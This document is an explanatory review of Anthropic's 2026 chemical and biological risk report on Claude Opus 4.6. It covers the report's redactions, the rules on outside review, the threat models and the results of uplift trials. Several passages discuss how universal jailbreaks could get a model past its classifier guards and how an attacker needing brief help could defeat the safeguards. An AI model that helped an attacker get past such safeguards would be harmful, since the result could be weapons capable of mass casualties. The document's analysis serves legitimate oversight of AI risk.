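# Anthropic's chemical and biological risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its outside reviews

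## The report, its redactions and who has seen the full text

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of how much its models add to the risk of catastrophe. The report covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power, the production of known chemical or biological (CB) weapons, and the production of novel ones. In the two CB sections, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, contributes little to the risk of a catastrophic attack.

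Readers outside Anthropic cannot check all of that argument because the company removed passages from the published text. Outside organisations have since examined parts of the report with access to non-public material. One of them, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the chemical and biological case.

Earlier Anthropic documents used the wider label CBRN, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic left those two out of this report, reasoning that knowledge, which an AI model can supply, speeds up chemical and biological work much more. People who want a radiological or nuclear weapon struggle to get the materials.

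### Chronology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 with a system card, the technical document that accompanies each of its new models. The card included the results of Anthropic's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests. On 10 February the company published a separate Sabotage Risk Report, which covers possible misconduct by the model itself, not weapons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed two successive versions of that report and published its review in March (METR, 2026). The Sabotage Risk Report is easy to confuse with the chemical and biological risk report because their titles are similar.

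Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February. The February Risk Report is the first that Anthropic produced under it. On 8 May METR published a review of only the report's section on automated research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged that the report's evidence did not establish this, and relied instead on evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections.

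A new 186-page Risk Report followed on 14 August, describing the situation up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed a long gap in one of the safeguards Anthropic had relied on in February.

Anthropic revised the RSP four times between the two reports. Version 3.3, dated 26 May, changed the threshold for novel weapons, according to the company's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The February verdict on novel weapons was therefore based on an older definition than any verdict after that date.

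### What a Risk Report is

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company as a whole, unlike a system card, which covers one model and is published when that model is released. It must cover all publicly deployed models and any internal model that poses significant risks beyond those of the public ones. For each threat, Anthropic must describe who might do what, what its models can do, which protections are in place and how well they work, and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

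The Opus 4.6 system card gives test results, such as the model's performance on virology questions. In the Risk Report, Anthropic combines such results with an account of its safeguards to reach an overall judgement of marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk is the level that would result if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company could have low marginal risk simply because its competitors were careless, so absolute risk is the stricter measure.

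The reports replaced a stricter commitment Anthropic had made before version 3, to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that a careful developer who stops while others carry on may leave the world less safe. For known CB weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using their products or stealing their models. Anthropic attempts that argument in the known-weapons section of the February report and concludes that it has succeeded.

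Anthropic's own specialists draft each report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The result goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

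### ASL-2 and ASL-3 protections

ASL stands for "AI Safety Level". In earlier versions of the RSP, each level came with a fixed list of controls. Anthropic found these lists too rigid for planning ahead, and since version 3 it has used the labels only for the sets of protections it already has in place.

ASL-2, the baseline, consists of a usage policy that forbids work on weapons, training to refuse harmful requests, checks on customers who fine-tune a model with their own data, and channels for reporting dangerous outputs. ASL-3 adds classifier guards, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous content. Some vetted users have exemptions that let them work without the guards. Anthropic also pays outside hackers to look for ways past the guards, hires firms to search the dark web for such methods, and applies tighter security to the model weights,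 the files of numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to stop most thieves. Anthropic does not claim that it would stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

In February Anthropic kept Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. The smaller Haiku 4.5 was under ASL-2, as were Sonnet 4 and a number of older models. The division dates from 2025, when Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, though it still could for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had no proof that Opus 4 could enable a beginner to produce a weapon, and in the February report it still writes of "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors pose.

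### The two verdicts

In the known-weapons threat (CB-1), individuals or small groups with basic technical training use AI to obtain and deploy an existing kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic rates its models' contribution to this risk as "very low but not negligible", for both marginal and absolute risk. In the novel-weapons threat (CB-2), a moderately resourced team with expert backing uses AI to create a new weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic rates this threat as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its summary gives no probability for either rating.

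Anthropic rates the risk from novel weapons higher than the risk from known ones, although novel weapons are harder to make. The two ratings rest on different grounds. For known weapons, Anthropic concedes that its ASL-3 models may already be able to help an attacker significantly, but it considers the risk very low because safeguards prevent attackers from getting that help. (It argues that its models under ASL-2 could offer little even to someone with full access.) For novel weapons, the only current protection in the summary is continued monitoring of what the models can do. That rating depends on Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 cannot yet give well-resourced actors uplift (a real improvement over what they could do without it) or give a novice enough assistance to develop such a weapon. If the capability tests missed something, that would directly weaken the novel-weapons rating.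 The known-weapons rating is more exposed to a failure in the safeguards, which is also the area where Anthropic withheld text.

### What the public text leaves out

The known-weapons section contains ten marked redactions, and an eleventh removes a whole appendix. In seven cases Anthropic kept the surrounding passage and added a footnote saying it had removed something. The other four, including the appendix, each remove a complete unit of text.

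| Place in the report | What is missing | Printed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls (4.5.2.3) | Part of the passage on manual vetting of exempt users | Public safety |
| Access controls (4.5.2.3) | Text next to the number of users with other exemptions | Public safety |
| Bug bounty (4.5.2.4) | Text next to the number of active hackers | Public safety |
| Threat intelligence (4.5.2.5) | Text next to the list of things that hired firms search for | Public safety |
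| Subsection 4.5.2.8 | An entire subsection on ASL-3 safeguards, title included | Public safety |
| Changes to safeguards (4.5.2.9), item 2 | Part of the item on new criteria for granting exemptions | Public safety |
| Changes to safeguards (4.5.2.9), item 3 | The entire item, one of five | None |
| Evidence on jailbreaks (4.6.2.2.1) | Text next to the statement that most jailbreaks make the model less capable | Public safety |
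| Threat variant 6 (4.6.2.3) | Part of the passage on stolen weights that become widely available | Public safety |
| Threat variant 7 (4.6.2.3) | The entire variant, one of eight | None |
| Appendix 7.7 | The entire appendix, title included | None in the contents list |

In this table, a jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. The threat variants are the routes by which, in Anthropic's analysis, an attacker might get sustained help from a model under ASL-3. In the first variant, the attacker uses a jailbreak that anyone can find on the internet. Anthropic introduces variants 2 to 8 as less likely than the first, and the public knows nothing else about variant 7. The missing appendix sits between one on the two protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Its title is missing too, so readers can't tell from the contents list whether it belongs to the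 CB case.

All ten redactions in the known-weapons section fall in the argument about safeguards. The table of capability results in the same section is complete, with scores, comparisons with human experts and, for several tests, Anthropic's thresholds. The contents list shows no missing heading in the novel-weapons section. An outside reader can therefore follow much of the evidence on what Opus 4.6 can do, but only part of the evidence that an attacker could not use those capabilities. For known weapons, the verdict on Opus 4.6 depends on the evidence about attackers. Readers cannot tell from the public text whether the withheld passages would strengthen or weaken Anthropic's case.

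Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions has some force, since a person who knew exactly how the company vets exempt users could prepare for the vetting. The RSP allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property protection, privacy and public safety, the last of which covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm. The known-weapons section does not list trade secrets among its reasons for redaction, whereas the Sabotage Risk Report cited commercial sensitivity as well as misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the forerunner of the safeguards argument, was also a redacted version of a fuller internal document.

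The unexplained redactions are harder to defend. When Anthropic published the February report, it had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to minimise redactions but had not promised to explain them. By version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, the company had committed to disclosing that each redaction exists and to aiming for a brief justification, though it warned that many justifications would be very general.

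### What "unredacted" means

Anthropic does not appear to have published the full CB sections or reissued the February report with fewer redactions, so references to an "unredacted" report are to a private copy. In May, METR expected an updated public version, but its review covered only automated research, and the changes it anticipated give no reason to expect more of the CB text.

Version 3.0 of the RSP committed Anthropic to sharing final, unredacted Risk Reports with all of its regular-clearance staff. Under the narrower commitment in version 3.4, at least 200 employees get the unredacted text and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted one. This also matters to outsiders, because Anthropic counts on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much.

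In a formal external review, Anthropic may redact the reviewers' copy only where it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, so even reviewers may not see the full text. METR also worked with non-public materials beyond the report, and one of its findings shows why that is useful. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 surveyed staff members believed Opus 4.6 could soon be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The sentence containing the error was already public, so an unredacted copy of the report would not have revealed it.

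### The rules on external review

Anthropic says it wants to make comprehensive, public review by outsiders a regular practice. It calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. However, version 3.0 requires a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, regardless of its skill in biology. For now, Anthropic measures this by asking whether the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust makes that decision. In the February report,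 Anthropic judged that none of its models had reached the research threshold, so it was not required to have the CB sections reviewed, however much of them it had redacted.

In a formal review, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer considers whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, sets out any disagreements, and recommends ways to lower the risk. The reviewer also assesses the general nature of the redactions, whether the reasons for them are sound, whether they strike a fair balance with the public's interest in knowing, and whether any of them bears on a point where the reviewer and Anthropic disagree. Reviewers must still respect confidentiality, so they can call a redaction unjustified but can't reveal the redacted text.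 Anthropic may not otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct.

Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved cannot have close personal ties to its staff. Earlier work with the company does not by itself disqualify a reviewer. SecureBio had advised Anthropic on its threat models and helped build some of the tests whose scores appear in the February report, so it knew the material unusually well but also had some stake in the methods under review.

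On 29 April 2026, with version 3.2, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust can request a review regardless of how capable the models are or how much text is missing, which closes part of the gap that the compulsory rule leaves for biology. However, the review may be private and may cover only some sections. When Anthropic published the August report, the Trust had not requested a review of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust should request one next time at the latest.

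## The reasoning about who might attack and how AI could help them

Anthropic relies on argument to judge how many people want to cause mass death, what stops them now, and how much an AI model would help them overcome those obstacles. Tests can't measure these things, though they can measure what Claude knows about virology or how well a volunteer plans with its help. Anthropic consulted SecureBio and the firm Deloitte, and drew on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its assumptions determine which test results matter and which safeguard failures count as serious.

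### The attacker with a known weapon

For known weapons, Anthropic notes that individuals and small groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder. It worries that a capable model could raise such people from novices to the level of experts, well beyond what the public internet allows. Anthropic concedes that terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons and casualties have been limited. Its criteria give lower priority to attacks that have been rare or mild, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Here, the reason is that attackers have lacked knowledge and skill, which a model might supply.

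Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) had already set out some of this reasoning. (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude.) Cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment have made materials less of an obstacle in biology, so a lack of know-how now accounts for more of the remaining protection. A model can also respond to problems as they arise during an experiment, which a website can't do. Getting materials is still an obstacle to building radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic left out, though it continues to work with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

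Within the CB category, Anthropic prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic because a contagious disease can spread far beyond its first victims. A chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which gives the authorities chances to intervene. Anthropic also considers biological attacks hard to defend against and likely to come with little warning. Every capability test in the two CB sections concerns biology, so the chemical part of the verdict depends mostly on this reasoning.

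### Why a small rise in probability matters

Anthropic ranks threats partly by expected damage, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms. It uses COVID-19 as the reference point for size, citing estimates that include 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking works. Suppose that without AI, a deliberately caused pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If AI raises the chance by a tenth, to 1.1 in 1,000, it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that without AI, a chemical attack that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, and even if AI doubled the chance, it would add only 10 more.

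This explains why pandemics come first, but it can't show how large the risk is. If the starting chance in the example were 1 in 100,000, AI would add 10 expected deaths a year instead of 1,000. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally, but neither CB section of the February report contains an estimate. In the August report, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic noted that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A verdict of "very low but not negligible" could therefore cover a wide range of expected harm.

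### The assumption that attackers need months of help

The argument about safeguards depends heavily on how an attacker would use the model. Anthropic expects making a biological weapon to take months. A non-expert would probably need substantial guidance throughout, through dozens of queries over weeks or months, so getting past the safeguards for a single afternoon would not help for long.

Anthropic uses this reasoning to decide which jailbreaks to worry about. It gives priority to "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work on one question after another across the whole subject and leave the model's abilities largely intact, so its answers stay specific, detailed and correct. Techniques that work only briefly or make the model noticeably worse get lower priority. When Anthropic later argues that jailbreaks are rare, it mainly means the universal ones.

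Anthropic admits that the assumption may be wrong, and that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out with no further help. The company says it cannot be confident about this, but it expects that someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing assistance. If one session were enough, Anthropic acknowledges that it would be less confident in its safeguards. Some protection would remain, because it designed the classifier guards to block short requests as well as long ones. Many jailbreaks also seem to degrade the model's answers, although Anthropic has done only limited testing of this.

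The safeguards would be considerably less effective against an attacker who needed only brief help. Fixing a jailbreak within a few days hinders an attacker who needs weeks of help, but not one who has already saved a plan. The rarity of jailbreaks would also be less reassuring, since the attacker would need to find only one. Even a jailbreak that worked on just a few questions could be enough if those were the ones the attacker needed answered.

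thezvi thinks this quite plausible. An attacker may be able to manage most of a project and lack only one or two things, in which case a single exchange could remove the obstacle. This objection has most force for people who already have considerable skill. The known-weapons threat concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, who would probably get stuck more often. But Anthropic also lists the skill of likely attackers among the things it is unsure about, so it can't rule out the person thezvi describes.

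Anthropic also assumes that attackers will ask for the kinds of help its safeguards cover, and it describes that coverage as "quite broad". It promises to reconsider the whole threat model if it changes its view of how long an attacker needs access, how many attackers there might be, or how complex their task is.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much a single session could achieve depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues that help a scientist time a reaction and the parts of a procedure that nobody writes down. If laboratory work depends on such skill and text cannot convey it, a novice might fail even with unlimited access to Claude. If a model can make up for a novice's lack of it by troubleshooting as the work proceeds, sustained access is the main danger, as Anthropic assumes. If tacit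 knowledge matters little, a good written plan could be enough.

In December 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify elements of successful technical projects that a language model can describe in words.

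Brent and McKelvey then questioned three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate guidance, and conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The dialogues don't support a conclusion this strong. People who stress tacit knowledge accept that a model can produce accurate instructions, but they doubt that a novice could follow them. The Norwegian case is better evidence on whether a novice could, but it involved explosives, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

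If Brent and McKelvey are right, however, the part of Anthropic's case most in doubt is its claim that older models could give an attacker little help even with full access. Anthropic relies on that claim to keep both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the more capable Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, without classifier guards.

Other specialists also doubt that tacit knowledge will remain a barrier. Harvard's Belfer Center believes that language models and open-source biological tools can help users make up for lacking knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted experts who named tacit knowledge as one reason rigorous testing is difficult in biology.

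In 2024 Anthropic ran its own small laboratory pilot, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many believe. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to settle the matter, and Anthropic co-sponsored a larger follow-up study.

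In February Anthropic still treated it as an open question whether tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. It cited disagreement among experts as one reason it could not tell from strong test scores how much real help an attacker would get. Its verdict on Opus 4.6 rests on the safeguards, so it does not depend on tacit knowledge being a strong barrier.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic claims that its known-weapons verdict holds for absolute risk, the stricter measure, as well as for marginal risk. It gives no separate argument for this, but the rest of the section makes the reason fairly clear. The case for low risk relies on the weakness of the ASL-2 models and the safeguards around the stronger ones, never on competitors being worse. If every developer had the same models and safeguards, an attacker who gave up on Claude would meet the same barriers elsewhere. In practice many would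 meet weaker ones, since Anthropic says that widely known jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current AI models that lack classifier guards. Anthropic could have used this to argue from marginal risk alone, but it did not.

Avoiding that argument also affects what the RSP requires of Anthropic. If Anthropic judged the absolute risk across the industry to be high and went ahead partly because its own contribution was small, version 3.4 of the policy would require it to publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

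The claim about absolute risk is the weaker of the two. If ten companies followed Anthropic's practices, an attacker would have ten sets of safeguards to probe and ten lists of exempt users to exploit. Even if each company added very little risk, the total could be several times higher, which Anthropic does not address.

Later in the report, Anthropic says its work may speed up other developers, who could train their own models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaked methods or attract investment because Claude has shown that such products sell. Those developers might not adopt comparable safeguards. Anthropic calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk but does not include them in the CB ratings.

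### Novel weapons and the chain of unlikely steps

For novel weapons, Anthropic instead considers a moderately well-resourced programme, possibly one run secretly in breach of international treaties. The model would act much like a team of world-class experts, suggesting hypotheses and helping to refine designs. Anthropic will also consider individuals and small groups if AI becomes capable enough to make them a plausible threat.

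For a catastrophe to occur, a well-resourced group would have to try to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeed, and then release it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It still makes the threat a priority because the damage could exceed that of almost any other threat it studies.

In February, Anthropic gave no numbers for the steps. In August, according to thezvi, it put the chance that a given actor would make an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful programme's weapon would be used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. According to thezvi, the overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times the single-actor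 figures, which would fit about ten actors.

thezvi objects that three steps make a short chain, that Anthropic itself believes the first is probably under way, and that history offers examples of accidental release. There is good support for the second point. In February Anthropic cited a US State Department report as credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. Later, in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a post about a newer Claude model, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive programmes. Running a weapons programme is not the same as trying to create something worse than any known pandemic, so the first step may still be unlikely. But it is hard to be confident of that when the programmes are secret.

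If AI makes success more likely, more groups may think an attack worth attempting. Better models could therefore raise both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. An estimate that holds the chance of an attempt fixed would then understate AI's contribution.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the kinds of AI help that would matter most, and described its tests as general indications of potential risk. This gap is more basic than uncertainty about a score. Without knowing which tasks hold a weapons programme back, Anthropic cannot know whether its tests cover them, and it would be hard to know what to block. Anthropic had not extended its classifier guards to all the relevant uses, and it worried that doing so could obstruct valuable medical and biological research.

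### The change in the novel-weapons threshold

The RSP sets a threshold for how much a model can assist with novel weapons before it needs stronger protection. In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. The August report was the first Risk Report to use the definition Anthropic adopted in version 3.3.

| | February 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier |
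| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Point of comparison | None given | Having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only the AI models of 2023 |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

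The new definition requires a more capable model. A model that made a weapons team much faster, but didn't remove its need for a leading specialist, could have met the old definition and would not meet the new one. But the new definition sets a lower threshold for harm, since a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 now counts.

Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic describes the revision as a clarification rather than a substantive change.

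That description is hard to accept in light of the August verdict. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, yet do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the old definition's "significantly help", but that definition also required harm far beyond COVID-19, so it is still uncertain whether the models would have crossed the old line. The new wording lets Anthropic acknowledge significant help without settling that question.

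thezvi accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new definition ignores other ways in which AI could help. He also objects to the practice of revising thresholds as models approach them. In his view a company may relax a rule when it has good evidence for doing so, but the bar should be much higher than it is now, particularly when a decision is pending. Otherwise the threshold no longer works as a commitment made in advance.

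If a model crosses the threshold, the RSP requires Anthropic to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share policy recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Anthropic can also take these steps earlier. thezvi expects Anthropic to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold, and to find a way around the threshold if a seemingly harmless model had technically crossed it.

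## Trials and interviews with human experts

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Anthropic cites three such trials in the chemical and biological sections of the February report. It also cites red teaming, in which experts question a model at length and judge how dangerous its help would be. In all of these studies, people wrote plans or held conversations, and nobody did laboratory work.

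Anthropic relied mainly on trials and red teaming for its verdict on novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 explains that the model scores so highly on most of the automated tests that these tests can no longer rule out the abilities of concern.

### The planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply contract workers, provided the participants. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic has not published.

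People with the internet alone scored 25% on average. Those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, meaning errors that would each be enough to stop it from working. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* had reported "some amount of uplift" for novices using the company's newest model. Deloitte later put the uplift from that generation's model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53 times. A similarly designed 2023 experiment by other researchers had found no significant difference between people with language models and people with only the internet.

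Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was just under 2.8 times, and its closeness to that threshold contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under ASL-3.

The published margins of error support that caution. Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score as 63% ± 13%. Dividing that range, 50% to 76%, by the control group's 25% gives an uplift of 2.0 to 3.0 times, which includes the 2.8 threshold. The control score was also uncertain, at 25% ± 13%, but the February table omits that margin.

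Anthropic does not define the "±". If it is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differed, the 95% range for the uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times for groups of nine. If it is the 95% margin of error on each average, the range is roughly 1.4 to 4.4 times. Either way, the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold.

The uncertainty matters more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from its score and left it under ASL-2. If "±" means the standard deviation, Sonnet 4's uplift was probably between 1.2 and 2.5 times, safely below the threshold. If it means the margin of error, the range extends to about 3.0. Anthropic also disclosed in 2025 that the snapshot of Sonnet 4 it tested was earlier and probably less capable than the released model. The February table repeats the 1.70 figure without that warning,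 even though the figure supports the claim that ASL-2 models could give little help to an attacker, even one with full access.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, questioned where the thresholds came from. Five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which would be impossible if scores are capped at 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether they are. If they are, the largest possible uplift in this trial was 4 times, and the lower threshold corresponded to a score of 70%. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative upper threshold. That would be reachable if it meant a score of 80%, but not if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3, since the evidence made the danger plausible and did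 not rule it out.

None of these figures describes Opus 4.6, because Anthropic did not repeat the trial on it. It says it reserves these expensive studies for models below the frontier, where it needs to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Any model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets ASL-3 automatically, so a new trial would not have changed that decision. But the remaining risk depends partly on how much an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed, and Anthropic has not measured this directly for novices using Opus 4.6. Its best evidence is a result from a model released nine months earlier.

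Other companies had published even less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial.

### Deloitte's interviews with the 2025 models

Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the same generation of models, with and without safeguards. Anthropic asked them to judge in writing whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, and set no numerical threshold.

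They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 was somewhat better than its predecessor in places, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors", though possibly not for those who would have noticed the errors. Anthropic did not repeat this exercise on Opus 4.6 either.

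### The virology trial

For its virology trial, Anthropic recruited people with PhD-level expertise to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to work with. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic ran the trial on three generations of Claude, but did not give every group the same amount of time.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
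|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The February Risk Report gives the Opus 4.6 result as 5.6 critical failures, which is the system card's figure for Opus 4.5. This looks like a copying error. It makes Opus 4.6 appear slightly more capable than it was in the trial but doesn't change the verdict, since both numbers are well above the threshold of 1.8.

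The more time people had, the fewer critical failures they made. Anthropic acknowledges that the unequal time may explain some of the differences. The results therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 is better or worse than Opus 4.5 at this task. They suggest that a few more days might reduce the errors further, and Anthropic expects a real attacker to spend months.

The comparison with the control groups, which had the same number of days but no model, is clearer. Anthropic reports that the groups with Claude made significantly fewer critical failures. Claude therefore helped experts considerably, and the rule-out depends entirely on how many errors remained.

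Anthropic uses the trial as evidence about novel weapons, although the task was to remake an existing virus. The company regards the task as representative of the specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. The trial also comes closest to measuring how much Opus 4.6 could help with a known pathogen. If trained virologists still made 6.6 critical failures with the model's help, a novice would presumably have made more on the same task. Anthropic does not make this argument in the known-weapons section, and its force would be limited because a novice might choose an easier agent.

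### How counting errors can rule out a danger

Anthropic calls a test a "rule-out" if a poor result shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A good result leaves open whether the model has the ability. The virology trial is a rule-out because a single critical failure makes a protocol useless. If nearly every protocol contains several such failures, almost nobody could succeed by following one of the protocols as written.

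If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 6.6 failures per protocol would leave about 1 protocol in 3,700 with none. An average of 1.8 would leave about 1 in 7. A skilled participant probably avoids many errors at once, so flawless protocols would be more common than these estimates.

Anthropic had previously set the threshold at 4.5 failures, where the same calculation gives about 1 flawless protocol in 180. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considers more representative of the obstacles people face in physically carrying out a complex protocol. A model now has to perform much better to cross the threshold. There is a case for the change, since a protocol with four fatal errors is still useless. But the warning would come late, because at the new threshold one attacker in seven might already have a workable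 protocol.

The change soon affected the result for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures, which the old threshold would have flagged.

The average could also fail as a safeguard before it reaches 1.8, because a mass attack requires only one good protocol and a group that averages six failures can include someone who makes none. The best result in a trial therefore matters as much as the mean, but Anthropic's threshold covers only the mean.

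Errors in a first draft also matter less if the user can correct them along the way with the model's help, as Anthropic expects an attacker to do. The number of errors after three days indicates how much work an attacker would have left, but the trial did not test whether the model could help them finish it.

### The creative biology trial

Designing a new weapon would require original ideas as well as the specialised knowledge needed to reconstruct a virus. To test for such ideas, Anthropic split 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into two groups, one with Claude and one with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Several experts, including specialists in the field and former government staff, graded each report independently.

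Anthropic had registered in advance that it would be concerned if the group with Claude did significantly better and at least some participants fully succeeded. That group scored about twice as high as the control group and produced more of the high-scoring reports. However, the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

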